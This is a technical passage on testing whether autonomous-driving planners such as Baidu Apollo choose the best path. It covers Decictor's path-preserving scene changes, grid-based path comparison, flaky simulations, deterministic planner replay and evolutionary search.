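Some of the cost functions that Baidu's engineers have published for Apollo do penalise objects that stand near a path without blocking it. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, describe an early planner that adds an obstacle cost to each candidate path. This cost depends on the distance *d* between the ego vehicle and the obstacle:

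- If *d* is greater than a limit *d*ₙ, the cost is zero.
- If *d* lies between a smaller limit *d*꜀ and *d*ₙ, the cost grows as the obstacle gets closer.
- If *d* is less than *d*꜀, the cost is so large that it effectively rules the path out.

Apollo's developers call the middle range the nudge range, because the car may shift sideways to leave more room. *Who is in Control?* (2020), a paper on attacks against car radar, lists minimum and maximum nudge distances of 0.2 and 1.1 metres among Apollo's parameters.

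In the case that opened this reference, the lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car was 2.1 metres wide. A car in the middle of the lane has 0.7 metres on each side, so a cone at the edge would be within the nudge range. With these settings, the two cones would have raised the cost of the old path even though the car fitted between them. This calculation is only an illustration, because the fault occurred in Apollo 7.0 and the cost function and parameters come from older publications.

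A later path optimiser for Apollo, described in *Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), has a different cost function. It adds up penalties for leaving the centre of the lane and for moving sideways. An optional term penalises the squared distance between the car and the centre of the free corridor, which is the space between obstacles and road edges.

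Suppose a cone takes 0.4 metres from the right side of the corridor. The centre of the corridor moves 0.2 metres to the left, so a car in the middle of the lane now gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 per metre, multiplied by the weight of the term. A path 0.2 metres further left no longer gets this penalty. Adding the cone has therefore lowered the penalty for one path, which breaks the first condition of the cost argument. But the effect is a small shift within the lane, which most people would not call a different path. Two matching cones on opposite sides would leave the centre where it was.

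Leaving a lane because of a cone can therefore be optimal under a planner's own cost function. Cheng and colleagues' test uses human judgement instead, and few drivers would leave a lane because of a cone 0.7 metres away. If the weights in the planner's cost function make it do so, those weights are wrong.

### How Decictor places new vehicles

Cheng and colleagues' tool, Decictor, does not calculate costs. It tries to keep new objects out of the space that the ego vehicle used in the original drive. The details appear in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Decision Optimality of Autonomous Driving via Metamorphic Testing*. To add a vehicle, the tool starts from a recording of the scene and works forward in steps of two seconds:

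1. It puts the new vehicle, at zero speed, in a place where it does not collide with anything.
2. It calculates the area that the new vehicle could reach in the next two seconds, given limits such as its top speed and steering angle. This area is a sector that fans out from the vehicle.
3. It calculates the area that the ego vehicle sweeps during the same two seconds of the recording, and subtracts this from the sector.
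4. It does the same for every other participant, and keeps only the part of the sector that is clear of all of them.
5. It picks a point in the remaining area as the new vehicle's next waypoint, moves the clock forward two seconds, and returns to step 2. If no area remains, it abandons the new vehicle.

In symbols, let *R*(*y*ₜ) be the sector that the new vehicle can reach from its position *y*ₜ, and let *S*ₚ be the area that participant *p* sweeps between *t* and *t* + Δ*t*. The area open to the new vehicle is

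*R*(*s*, *t*, Δ*t*) = ⋂ₚ [*R*(*y*ₜ) ∖ *S*ₚ]

The sign ∖ means "without", and ⋂ₚ means the area common to the results for every participant *p*, here including the ego vehicle.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second and covers the stretch from 40 to 60 metres between the fourth and sixth seconds. The new vehicle must stay out of that stretch during those two seconds but can occupy it before and after. It can also stand in the ego vehicle's lane at the 100-metre mark if it leaves before the ego vehicle arrives.

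Step 4 deals with how other drivers react to the new vehicle. The other vehicles in these tests follow fixed scripts, so they cannot brake for it and open a gap. They could still collide with it, which would change the scene for the ego vehicle. Keeping the new vehicle out of their space prevents such collisions.

The formula restricts where the new vehicle may be at the end of each step. As written, it allows the new vehicle to end a step on the far side of the ego vehicle's strip, even though it would have to cross the strip to get there. It also allows the new vehicle to end a step in a place that the ego vehicle will pass through early in the next step. These cases may explain why a few changes still obstruct the old path.

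### Why the vehicles in the seed stay

Decictor can also remove participants, but only those it added itself, because removing a participant of the seed scenario may affect the optimal path, according to Cheng and colleagues. Every changed scene is therefore the seed plus some additions. If traffic is scripted, any drive that is possible in the changed scene was also possible in the seed. The additions open up no new paths, but they could still change the cost of the old path.

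Removing objects is useful because a tool that only adds them eventually fills the road, and the ego vehicle then fails to reach its destination. In each round, the earlier version chooses at random between adding and removing. The later version can also change participants.

### The length of the time step

If the step is zero, the tool checks only single instants. The new vehicle must not overlap the ego vehicle at the fourth or sixth second, but it may cut across in front of the ego vehicle at the fifth. If the step is two seconds, the new vehicle must stay out of the whole strip between the ego vehicle's positions at the fourth and sixth seconds.

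A longer step closes a longer strip of road. At 10 metres per second, a four-second step would close 40 metres. In preliminary experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that longer steps produced more valid changes but fewer non-optimal decisions. They explain that the new vehicle then interacts less with the ego vehicle and influences its decisions less.

Two seconds is therefore a compromise. Adding a vehicle parked three streets away would almost certainly leave the best path unchanged, but the tester would learn hardly anything about the planner from it. Changes close to the old path reveal the most about the planner, but they are also the most likely to alter which path is best.

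### The replay test

Cheng and colleagues count a change as valid if the ego vehicle completes the driving task when sent along its old path in the changed scene. They also ran variants of the tool with parts of the method switched off. The table gives the share of valid changes and the average number of non-optimal decision scenarios found by each variant. The study used four seed scenarios in its earlier version and six in its later one.

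| Variant | Valid, six seeds | Scenarios found, six seeds | Valid, four seeds | Scenarios found, four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.9% | 63.9 | 98.1% | 46.0 |
| No constraint on placement | 69.2% | 25.8 | 70.8% | 14.5 |
| Time step of zero | 77.2% | 45.3 | 79.9% | 28.6 |
| Adding only, no removal | 96.2% | 41.2 | 97.9% | 27.2 |

Without the constraint, almost a third of the changes obstructed the old path, compared with more than a fifth when the time step was zero. Most of the improvement therefore comes from checking the space between instants. Both versions of the study report nearly the same percentages.

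The constraint also raised the number of non-optimal decisions found. The earlier version compares two tools that add and remove objects at random, and the number rose from 5.4 without the constraint to 19.7 with it. This version discards scenes that fail the replay, which explains part of the increase but not all of it, because the constraint raised the share of valid changes by only about a third, from 73.3% to 97.2%. Unconstrained objects probably also caused collisions and standstills, which do not count as non-optimal decisions.

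A high share of valid changes does not by itself make a good test. The variant that only adds objects had almost as many valid changes as the full method but found about a third fewer non-optimal decisions. The later version also reports that 95.5% of the changes made by scenoRITA, a tool that generates test scenarios for planners, are valid. This share is high because the changes mostly fall outside the space the ego vehicle uses.

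Tools designed to find crashes obstruct the old path much more often. In the earlier version, 40.8% of AVFuzzer's changes were valid, as were 53.4% of SAMOTA's and 33.6% of BehAVExplor's. These tools are meant to provoke collisions, so this is not a defect, but testers who use their scenes cannot assume that the ego vehicle should have kept its old path.

### A drivable path may no longer be the best

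A successful replay proves that the ego vehicle could still drive its old path, but not that the path was still the best one, and the test needs both. The earlier version's formal definition requires only that the ego vehicle can still take its old path after the change. But taking a different path shows that a planner has chosen badly only if the old path is still the best.

In the junction example, a cone adds 2.0 to the cost of the clear lane. The lane still passes the replay, but it now costs 12.0, while the adjacent lane costs 11.5. The test would report a planner that switched lanes, even though switching was the right choice.

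The original path may also no longer be the best one if it passes too close to a new vehicle. A car completes the task if it reaches its destination without a collision, even if it passes 10 centimetres from that vehicle. A planner that normally keeps at least 20 centimetres away would reject such a path, and most passengers would prefer that. A stricter replay could also require a minimum distance, or limit how much the smallest distance may shrink compared with the original drive.

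For some of the scenes that Decictor found, there is little doubt that the old path was still the best. In one, the tool added five static obstacles beside the ego vehicle's path, and a replay confirmed that the path was still clear. The ego vehicle steered around the obstacles and changed lanes four times. The obstacles might have justified driving slightly slower, but it is hard to think of a reasonable cost function that would rate four lane changes as better than staying on the old path.

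### Judging the planner with hindsight

In the replay, the tester also knows where the new vehicle went during the whole drive, while the planner had only a prediction. A path that turns out to be the best may therefore not have been the best choice at the time.

In one scene that Cheng and colleagues describe, the tool placed a slow vehicle far ahead on the ego vehicle's best path. The slow vehicle would have moved away before the ego vehicle arrived, so the replay succeeded. But the driving system treated the slow vehicle as stationary, stopped changing lanes and took a less efficient path.

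Some invented numbers show when that would be sensible. Suppose the old path costs 10.0 if the slow vehicle moves away in time and 16.0 if it stays, because the ego vehicle then has to stop behind it. The alternative costs 11.5 either way. If the probability that the vehicle stays is *p*, the expected cost of the old path is

10.0 × (1 − *p*) + 16.0 × *p* = 10.0 + 6.0 × *p*

This is less than 11.5 only if *p* is below 0.25. A planner that reasonably estimates the probability at 40% should take the alternative, and the test would report a fault whenever the vehicle happened to move.

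The new vehicles may be especially hard to predict because the tool samples each waypoint from the permitted area, so they have no particular destination. A real driver who pulls out slowly usually has one, and other drivers can often guess it from the lane, speed and indicators.

This objection has two good answers. First, the prediction module is part of the driving system, so a poor prediction is a fault of the system even if the planner responded to it sensibly. Cheng and colleagues describe the slow-vehicle case as an inaccurate prediction. Second, the planner makes a new decision at every cycle and could often wait a few seconds before giving up a lane. If the vehicle starts to move while the lane change is still possible, a good planner should return to its original path. Neither answer helps if the evidence available before the last moment to change lanes suggested that the vehicle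 would stay.

The objection does not apply to scenes in which the tool added only cones, provided the other traffic moves as it did in the original drive, because cones do not move and the planner in these experiments receives their exact positions. Of the four cases that the earlier version describes in detail, two involve static obstacles and two involve moving vehicles. In the other case with a moving vehicle, the system wrongly expected a slow vehicle to change to the left lane, and took a worse path as a result. A tester who wants clear evidence about the planner could therefore report the two kinds of scene separately. The tester could also repeat a failed run with the new vehicle's true future movements in place of the predictions. If the planner then keeps its old path, the failure was due to a bad prediction or to a movement that nobody could have predicted.

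### The authors' reply and the role of human review

Cheng and colleagues do not claim that their changes are guaranteed to leave the best path unchanged, and they rely on people to check the scenes the tool reports. They add in the earlier version of the paper that the planner's decision in a rejected scene was not necessarily optimal, since one reviewer's doubt was enough to exclude the scene.

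Having people review the paths addresses the first objection better than the second. A reviewer who compares both paths in the changed scene can judge whether the new one was worse, including how a cone affects comfort or clearance. But a reviewer who watches the complete recording also sees where the added vehicle went after the decision. To avoid hindsight, reviewers would have to see only what happened before the decision and then choose a path.

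People also differ in how they judge changed scenes. *AutoMT* had users rate 118 follow-up test cases for consistency with the originals. The mean rating was 3.61, and 64.5% of the cases scored above "neutral", but agreement between the raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some complaints were about blurred or unnatural images, which do not arise when a simulator supplies exact object data. The ratings also concerned realism and consistency, not the choice of path, so they are only indirect evidence about reviews like Cheng and colleagues'.

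### Relations with looser conditions

Other researchers accept changes without any geometric check. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) present CoCoMEGA, a tool that tests a complete driving system with metamorphic relations. One of these requires the steering angle to stay consistent when the weather changes. They argue that relations can be useful without being perfect or complete, and that domain experts can improve them over time. Experts who assessed the violations CoCoMEGA found judged most of them to be real safety risks.

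That result supports using imperfect relations to find safety problems. It gives weaker support for using them to find non-optimal paths, because an expert can recognise a dangerous manoeuvre without knowing the best path.

The same group's later tool, CoCoMagic, depends less on each relation being exactly right. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes relations under which steering should stay the same when the tester adds other road users. The tool runs the original and changed scenes on two versions of the driving software and looks for cases where one version violates the relation much more than the other.

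If an added pedestrian gives the car a good reason to steer away, two competent versions of the planner will both do so, and the tool will measure little difference between them. Comparing versions can therefore filter out many cases in which the change to the scene altered the best path. But it misses any fault that both versions share, and it can make an improvement look like a fault if only the new version steers away from the pedestrian.

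## Deciding whether two drives took the same path

After the ego vehicle drives the seed scenario and the changed one, the tester has two lists of recorded positions and must decide whether they describe the same path. Almost every planner would fail if the lists had to match point by point.

Planners rarely reproduce their own trajectories exactly, even when the scene stays the same. Huai and colleagues recorded 231,463 trajectories that Apollo's planner issued in test scenarios, then ran the same scenarios again. On average, a rerun reproduced only 1,116 of them exactly (about 0.5%).

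### The grid check

Cheng and colleagues use a coarser comparison as their consistency check. They divide the map into 2-metre cells and list the cells that contain at least one recorded position of the ego vehicle. If *C*(*s*) is the set of cells for the drive in scenario *s*, the similarity of two drives is

|*C*(*s*) ∩ *C*(*s*′)| / |*C*(*s*) ∪ *C*(*s*′)|

The score is the number of cells that both drives entered divided by the number that at least one of them entered. It ranges from 0 for drives with no cell in common to 1 for drives through exactly the same cells. Cheng and colleagues treat two drives as the same path if the score is above 0.6, a threshold they set by experiment.

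Suppose the route is a straight 200 metres, or 100 cells. In the changed scene, the car moves into the next lane for 40 metres and then returns. It misses 20 of the original cells and enters 20 new ones, so the drives share 80 cells out of 120. The score is 0.67, and the drives count as the same path. If the car stays in the next lane for 60 metres, the score is 70/130 = 0.54, and the drives count as different paths.

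More generally, if both paths have the same length and a fraction *x* of each is not covered by the other, the score is (1 − *x*)/(1 + *x*). This equals 0.6 when *x* = 0.25, so a detour that replaces less than a quarter of the route passes.

The limit changes if the detour is longer than the stretch it replaces. For a detour twice as long, the score is (1 − *x*)/(1 + 2*x*), and the car can leave only about 18% of the old path before it fails. But a car that drives the whole old path and adds a loop round the block keeps all the old cells. On the 200-metre route, it could drive an extra 130 metres and still score 100/165 = 0.61.

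The recorder must also record positions often enough. At 10 metres per second, a position every half-second leaves gaps of 5 metres, so the recorder misses whole cells, and two identical drives can have recorded positions in different cells.

### Cases the grid check gets wrong

The formula ignores time, so it cannot detect a needless stop of any length. A car that follows the old path but stops for two minutes beside a harmless cone enters the same cells as before and scores 1. If the stop lasts until the simulation times out, Decictor sets the run aside as a failed task. Over-cautious decisions include stopping, waiting or detouring for something when ordinary driving norms give no reason to, and the check can find only some of them.

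A short but risky lane change can also pass if the route is long. The 60-metre lane change that failed on the 200-metre route scores 470/530 = 0.89 on a 1,000-metre route. The score depends on where the tester put the destination, and it would be the same if the car had swerved into the oncoming lane. Scoring each 100-metre stretch separately would reveal the lane change, because a stretch containing all of it would score 20/80 = 0.25.

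Small sideways shifts cause the opposite error. If a cell boundary runs along the lane, and the car is 5 centimetres to its left in one drive and 5 centimetres to its right in the other, the pair scores 0. If the boundary is elsewhere, two drives 1.9 metres apart can score 1.

Cheng and colleagues once call the check a "lane-grid measurement", but they do not say how the cells line up with the lanes. Aligning them would not solve the problem, because the width of a 3.5-metre lane is not a whole number of 2-metre cells. If the first cell started at the lane's left edge, its right edge would be only 25 centimetres from the middle of the lane.

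On a road at a slight angle to the grid, the path moves from one row of cells to the next at intervals. A steady sideways shift of *d* metres then puts about *d*/2 of the path in a different row. A half-metre shift changes about a quarter of the cells and lowers the score to about 0.6, though few people would call that a different path. The tester could count neighbouring cells as shared, but some moves into the next lane would then also count as the same path.

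Two drives also fail the check when they take different but equally good routes. If two clear lanes lead to the same exit and the car uses a different one each time, the drives share few cells. The score measures only how much the paths differ, not which is better. Cheng and colleagues rely on their own review of the reported scenes to remove such cases.

The number of scenes left after this review varied by manoeuvre. The table shows the average results of a search in the four-seed version of the study.

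| Seed scenario | Scenes flagged | Confirmed by all reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Right turn | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| U-turn | 15.7 | 6.7 |
| Left turn | 9.4 | 3.9 |

One likely reason is that a car following a lane has one obvious best path, while a turning car often has several acceptable ones. Reviewers could approve more than one path in the seed scenario, and the tool could then compare each new drive with the most similar approved path.

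### Other ways to compare drives

**Average distance.** Decictor steers its search with a finer measure, the average distance from the new drive to the old path:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ min ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*‖

The formula averages the distance from each of the *n* positions *p*ᵢ in the new drive to the nearest position *p* in the old one. Because it has no cell boundaries, a small shift produces a small distance. But different kinds of deviation can give the same average. A car that spends a fifth of its route in the next lane, 3.5 metres away, has an average distance of 0.7 metres, and so does a car that drives 0.7 metres off-centre all the way. The largest distance would distinguish them, since it is 3.5 metres for the first car and 0.7 metres for the second.

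A needless stop can even hide a lane change. Suppose the recorder takes ten positions per second and the car drives the 200 metres at 10 metres per second, with 40 of its 200 positions in the next lane. If the car also stops for a minute on the old path, the recorder adds 600 positions at distance zero, and the average distance falls from 0.7 to 0.175 metres.

Huai and colleagues instead compare where two planned trajectories put the car at the same moment. This "lock-step" distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps between matching points. It detects delays but does not distinguish them from changes in path. A car that sets off one second late and then drives at 10 metres per second is 10 metres behind at every moment, even if it follows the same line.

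**Lane sequence.** A tester can list the lanes the car used in each drive, in order, and compare the lists. This method detects a brief lane change on a route of any length and ignores shifts within a lane. It needs a rule for when a car that touches the line counts as having changed lanes, and it does not work well where lanes are unmarked, such as in car parks.

**Homotopy class.** Two paths with the same start and end are homotopic if one can be gradually moved onto the other without crossing an obstacle. Imagine a rubber band held at both ends and laid along the first path. If it can slide sideways onto the second path without catching on anything, the paths belong to the same homotopy class. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) states this formally. Paths *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are homotopic if there is a continuous map *η*(*α*, *γ*) into the space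 where the car can drive, with

*η*(*α*, 0) = *τ*₁(*α*), *η*(*α*, 1) = *τ*₂(*α*), *η*(0, *γ*) = start, *η*(1, *γ*) = end

The variable *α* runs from 0 to 1 along a path, and *γ* runs from the first path to the second. According to the paper, checking whether two trajectories are in the same class can take a lot of computation.

In the junction case, the old path went between the two cones. The new path came from the adjacent lane, so it passed outside one of the cones. That cone lies between the two paths, which puts them in different classes. The original scene had no cones, so nothing separated the paths there. The tester must therefore compare both paths using the obstacles in the changed scene.

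Homotopy classes do not always match what a driver would call different paths. Changing lanes on an empty road does not change the class, but passing a small cone on the left and passing it on the right are different classes, even if the two paths are a metre apart. *Synchronous Maneuver Searching and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) deals with lane changes by treating lanes as separate destinations. In its example of a blocked right-hand lane, it counts three classes: stopping behind the obstacles, moving to the left lane and staying there, and going round the obstacles and returning.

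When other vehicles are moving, the comparison has to include time. A car may end up in the same lane whether it follows a bus or overtakes it, but it will be behind the bus in one case and ahead of it in the other. *Spatiotemporal motion planning with combinatorial reasoning for autonomous driving* (2022) therefore distinguishes manoeuvres by the order of overtaking as well as by the side on which the car passes each obstacle. It cites an argument by Söntges and Althoff that the strict mathematical definition does not group driving trajectories suitably.

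The strict definition also requires a common end point, which planned trajectories often lack. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) removes this requirement by classifying the ego vehicle's motion relative to every other vehicle as clockwise, counter-clockwise or neither. For example, when the ego vehicle overtakes another vehicle on the left, the direction from the ego vehicle to the other vehicle turns clockwise, from straight ahead, to the right, to behind.

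**The planner's decision.** A tester with access to the software can compare decisions such as "cruise" and "stop". Huai and colleagues describe how PlanFuzz, the tool from *Too Afraid to Drive*, does this by altering the planner's input and checking whether its high-level behaviour changes. This detects a needless stop as soon as the planner decides on it. But PlanFuzz requires testers to modify the planner's code and choose suitable inputs by hand, and a learned planner may have no explicit decisions to compare. The comparison can also flag a decision to stop that the planner reverses a moment later, with hardly any effect on the drive.

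**Travel time.** Comparing arrival times catches long stops and slow detours, and it accepts an alternative route that is just as quick. It misses a dangerous lane change that adds no time.

The table shows how these checks handle the four cases. Ideally, a check would report the first two and pass the last two.

| Check | Long needless stop | Brief lane change on a long route | Small shift within a lane | Equally good lane |
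|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | Passes | Passes | Sometimes reports | Reports |
| Average distance | Passes | Usually passes | Passes | Usually reports |
| Lane sequence | Passes | Reports | Passes | Reports |
| Homotopy class, ignoring time | Passes | Reports if an obstacle separates the paths | Usually passes | Reports if an obstacle separates the paths |
| Planner's decision | Reports | Usually reports | Passes | Usually reports |
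| Travel time | Reports | Usually passes | Passes | Passes |

Comparing both lane sequence and travel time would give the right answer in the first three cases, and requires only a map and a recording of the drive. The case of the equally good lane would still need human judgement, or a seed scenario with more than one approved path.

### How results depend on the threshold

Most of these checks turn a gradual difference into a pass or fail, so the number of reported faults depends on the threshold. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in November 2025 with neural networks that calculate a steering angle from a camera image. They altered 5,615 road images, for example by adding a car or rain. Some of their metamorphic relations required the steering angle to stay nearly the same, and others required it to change.

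For a network called Chauffeur, the average share of tests that violated a relation fell steeply as the threshold rose:

| Threshold | Violations |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37.8% |
| 0.02 | 22.0% |
| 0.05 | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |

The highest figure is more than 90 times the lowest for the same network and images. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 for their main results because earlier work had found it a fair compromise. Lowering the threshold detects more failures but makes the results less reliable, because smaller differences are also reported.

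The three networks tested, including Chauffeur, won prizes in a competition that the online school Udacity launched in 2016, so the percentages don't show how current driving software would perform. The tests also judged responses to single images, not whole drives.

The same problem affects the grid check. A detour of equal length can replace up to a third of the route at a threshold of 0.5, and up to 11% at 0.8. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a different threshold would change which drives count as non-optimal, and they use unanimous human review to limit the effect. But the reviewers see only the scenes the check flagged, so they can remove false alarms but not recover faults it missed.

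Publishing the distribution of scores would help readers judge the results. If most flagged drives score below 0.2, choosing a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6 makes little difference. If many drives score about 0.55, the number of flagged drives depends heavily on that choice.

### Differences between runs of the same scene

Even a very low score does not prove that the added cones made the car leave its path, because the path can differ between repeated simulations of the same scenario with the same software. Huai and colleagues cite *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty* (Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues, 2023), which reports diverging paths in repeated runs.

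In one example, the ego vehicle went round a stationary vehicle and approached a car waiting at a red light. It usually stopped behind that car, but sometimes it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the car. It avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs.

Huai and colleagues then collected 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, including Decictor. The ego vehicle collided in 658 of them on the first run. When they ran each scenario nine more times, 471 of the collisions happened every time, but 187 (28%) did not. The path may change more often than this, since a car can take a different path without changing whether it crashes.

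The variation depends strongly on the simulator and the driving software. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) studied flaky tests, whose results change between runs with the same scenario and software. In CARLA, a detailed simulator built on a game engine, 43.6% of the benchmark scenarios were flaky. In the simpler MetaDrive, only 0.3% were (3 of 1,000). The two simulators ran different driving software, so the simulators alone may not explain the difference.

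Their earlier study, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), describes a CARLA scenario in which the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way junction. Over ten runs, the ego vehicle sometimes crossed safely, sometimes hit the red car and sometimes got stuck facing it. In another outcome, it got stuck, tried to force its way through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The researchers suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions led to these outcomes.

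Learned planners can add variation of their own. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a generative system that can choose different actions given the same instruction and starting situation. A planner that samples trajectories at random could do the same unless the tester fixes the random numbers.

An automated search makes the problem worse because it tries many scenes and keeps those in which the car left its path, including chance departures if it runs each scene only once. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search can produce flaky tests this way. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flaky simulations are common and can significantly change the results of randomised searches.

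Chance alone would explain the number of scenes Decictor flagged if the planner left the seed's path in about 6% of runs regardless of what was in the scene. Decictor needs about 78 seconds per scene, so a four-hour search covers about 185 scenes. With four seeds, it flagged an average of 11.5 scenes per search, or about 6%.

The results of the other tools make it unlikely that the planner often left its path by chance. On the lane-following seed, Decictor flagged 9.0 scenes per search, while AVFuzzer, SAMOTA and BehAVExplor flagged none in ten searches each, with the same driving software, simulator and grid check. On the left-turn seed, random changes produced 0.3 flagged scenes per search, compared with Decictor's 9.4. More of the other tools' scenes were excluded because the changes obstructed the old path. But if the planner often left its path by chance, some of their remaining scenes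 should have shown it.

### Replaying the planner on its own

The planning modules of Apollo and Autoware are deterministic, according to Huai and colleagues, who confirmed this with the developers of both systems. A module that processes the same inputs in the same order produces the same trajectories. Variation between drives comes from the timing of the messages that reach the planner.

DeFT, Huai and colleagues' tool, uses this to reproduce a failure reliably. It first records the messages the modules exchange during an ordinary simulation. For each trajectory the planner issued, it then works out which messages the planner had probably just read. It excludes messages sent after the trajectory, favours recent ones, and never goes back to a message older than the one used in the previous cycle. Finally, it feeds these sets of messages to the planner in order, without running the rest of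 the system, and checks the output against the recording.

This reproduced 224,888 of the 231,463 trajectories exactly, or 97%, compared with 0.5% from rerunning the scenario. It also reproduced the faulty trajectory behind each of the 658 collisions every time. The tool needs no changes to the driving software. Having the planner save its own inputs instead increased its response time by 23%, which could alter the drive.

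DeFT looks for collisions, but its method would also work for finding out why a car leaves its best path. An engineer could find the first snapshot in which the planner leaves the lane, delete the cones from it and run the planner again. If the planner now keeps the lane, the cones caused the change at that moment, since every other input was the same. If the planner also uses earlier snapshots, the engineer would have to delete the cones from those too for a fair comparison.

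The replay leaves out the prediction and control modules, so it cannot show whether they would respond differently in another run. It also takes the car's positions from the recorded drive. If engineers repair the planner and it now chooses the clear lane, the next snapshot still places the car where the old planner had taken it. The replay can show that the planner no longer produces the faulty trajectory, but finding out where the car would end up requires a new simulation of the whole system.

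A replay also doesn't show how often the failure happens, because it reproduces a departure that occurs once in 50 runs just as reliably as one that occurs every time.

### Rerunning the unchanged scene

Testers can measure run-to-run variation by running the unchanged seed scenario many times. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated an identical simulation 30 times before comparing models of how a car moves. The results varied even without simulated sensor noise, because the timing of the software modules varied and the motion controller's equation solver was non-deterministic.

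Cheng and colleagues repeated each search ten times to allow for variation. This makes the average number of flagged scenes more reliable, but it does not show whether the ego vehicle would leave its path again if a flagged scene were rerun, or whether it always keeps to that path in the seed scene.

Suppose a tester runs the seed and a changed scene with cones 20 times each. If the car keeps its path in all 20 runs of the seed but in only 4 runs with the cones, the cones almost certainly matter. If it keeps its path in 15 runs of the seed and 14 with the cones, there is no good evidence that the cones matter. A single run of each scene could give the same result in both cases.

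Showing that chance departures are rare takes many runs. If the car keeps its path in all 30 runs of the seed, the tester can be 95% confident that it leaves the path less than about 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs. At 67 seconds per simulation, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 30 runs take about half an hour and 300 take more than five hours.

Rerunning only the flagged scenes takes fewer runs than repeating every scene. If the car leaves its path by chance in 6% of runs, the probability that it does so in two further runs is 0.06² = 0.36%. But requiring a departure in every rerun would discard real faults that occur only some of the time, so the tester should compare how often the car leaves its path with and without the change.

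Repeated runs of the seed also help the tester choose a threshold. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) sets a tolerance for how much vehicles' paths may vary between runs of the same test. For the grid check, the tester could score pairs of seed runs against each other. If they all score above 0.85, a score of 0.5 in the changed scene is unusual. If some pairs of seed runs also score 0.5, the reviewers should watch those drives. The car may have shifted slightly across a cell boundary, or the planner may sometimes abandon the best path even when nothing has changed.

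## Searching for scenes in which the planner leaves the best path

Before testers can compare two drives, they need a changed scene that might make the planner leave its path. They can add vehicles and cones in endless combinations, and each run takes about a minute, so they cannot simulate every combination.

### Why random changes rarely reveal a failure

A useful change to the scene makes the planner choose a different path while leaving the old path clear and letting the ego vehicle finish safely. Objects far from the vehicle rarely influence the planner, and those close to it often block the path. When Cheng and colleagues added and removed objects at random, without constraining their positions, only about one scene in 75 contained a non-optimal decision.

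Some failures may also occur only when several objects are in the right places. Suppose a planner leaves its lane only when cones stand on two particular spots, and a randomly placed cone has a 1 in 50 chance of landing on each. A tool that adds two cones at random to the seed scenario will hit both spots about once in 1,250 attempts, or once every 24 hours at 69 seconds per attempt.

Suppose that a cone on either spot alone makes the car move over slightly. A tool that measures this shift can keep the scene with the first cone and then add the second. On average, it needs 25 attempts to place the first cone and 50 more to place the second.

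Researchers who test image classifiers can search faster by calculating the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output. They can then alter all the pixels at once to make a wrong label more likely.

Searching for these scenes is difficult because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the possible inputs are discontinuous and changes must obey physical laws. For example, a tool can add one or two cones but not one and a half, and it cannot make a vehicle jump sideways.

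Hand-written rules also make it hard to search using gradients. Apollo compares the free width of a lane with the width of the car, and the result changes only when the free width crosses a limit. Moving a cone by a centimetre usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and does not show which way to move the cone. A learned planner has gradients, but computing them through a whole drive also requires a differentiable simulator, and most simulators are not differentiable.

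### Decictor's search loop

Decictor uses an evolutionary search, which makes random changes, keeps the most promising results and changes those again. It works with a population of four scenarios, a size that Cheng and colleagues took from the crash-finding tool AVFuzzer. At the start, all four are copies of the seed. Each round has five steps:

1. Decictor makes a path-preserving change to each of the four scenarios.
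2. It runs the four new scenarios in the simulator.
3. It drops any scenario in which the ego vehicle collides or fails to reach its destination.
4. It applies the grid check to the remaining drives. If the path differs from the one in the seed, it records the scenario as a non-optimal decision scenario.
5. It gives a score to each new scenario in which the car kept its path, pools these with the four old ones, and keeps the four with the highest scores for the next round.

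Suppose one new scene in the first round ends in a collision, and in the other three the car's average distance from its old path is 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 metres. Decictor keeps the three scenes without a collision and one copy of the seed. In the next round it adds another object to each, including the scene where the average distance was already 0.30 metres.

Step 4 always compares the new drive with the drive in the seed. If Decictor compared it with the previous round's drive instead, the path could shift a little each time and end up in another lane without failing the check.

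In the four-seed version of the study, Decictor's rule for placing new objects keeps them out of the space that the ego vehicle used in the scene being changed, not the space it used in the seed. So if the car has already left a short stretch of its original path, a new object could be placed there. Such cases must be rare, because the original path remained drivable after about 98% of changes.

Each score also comes from a single run, so a scene in which the car strayed by chance can stay in the population for many rounds. Occasionally rerunning the four retained scenes would expose such flukes but leave less time for new scenes.

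### The score that guides the search

The score has two parts. The first is the average distance, in metres, from the new drive to the old path. The second measures how much the car's speed, acceleration and heading at each moment differ from those in the old drive. A slight change of heading may barely change the car's position, but Cheng and colleagues treat it as a sign that a further change to the scene could make the car take a different path.

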